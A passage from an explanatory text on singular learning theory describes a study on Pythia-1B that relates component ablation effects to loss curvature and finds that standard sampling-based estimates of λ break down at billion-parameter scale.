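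Scale is another difficulty. One early doubt listed in *Timaeus's First Four Months* was whether anyone could estimate the theory's main quantities in large enough models. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested this on Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, at 154 points in its training. For each of 144 parts of the model, they measured how much removing the part changed the model's predictions about brackets, and how steeply the loss curved around the part's weights. Changes in the two measures had a typical correlation of 0.51, largely because both followed a trend across the whole model.

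They also found a problem with the usual way of estimating λ, which samples weights near the trained ones. At this scale, the sampling moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When Ji and colleagues kept the samples close enough to preserve the predictions, the estimates reflected only the distribution they had assumed at the start. Some published values of λ for large language models may therefore give little information about the solution reached by training.
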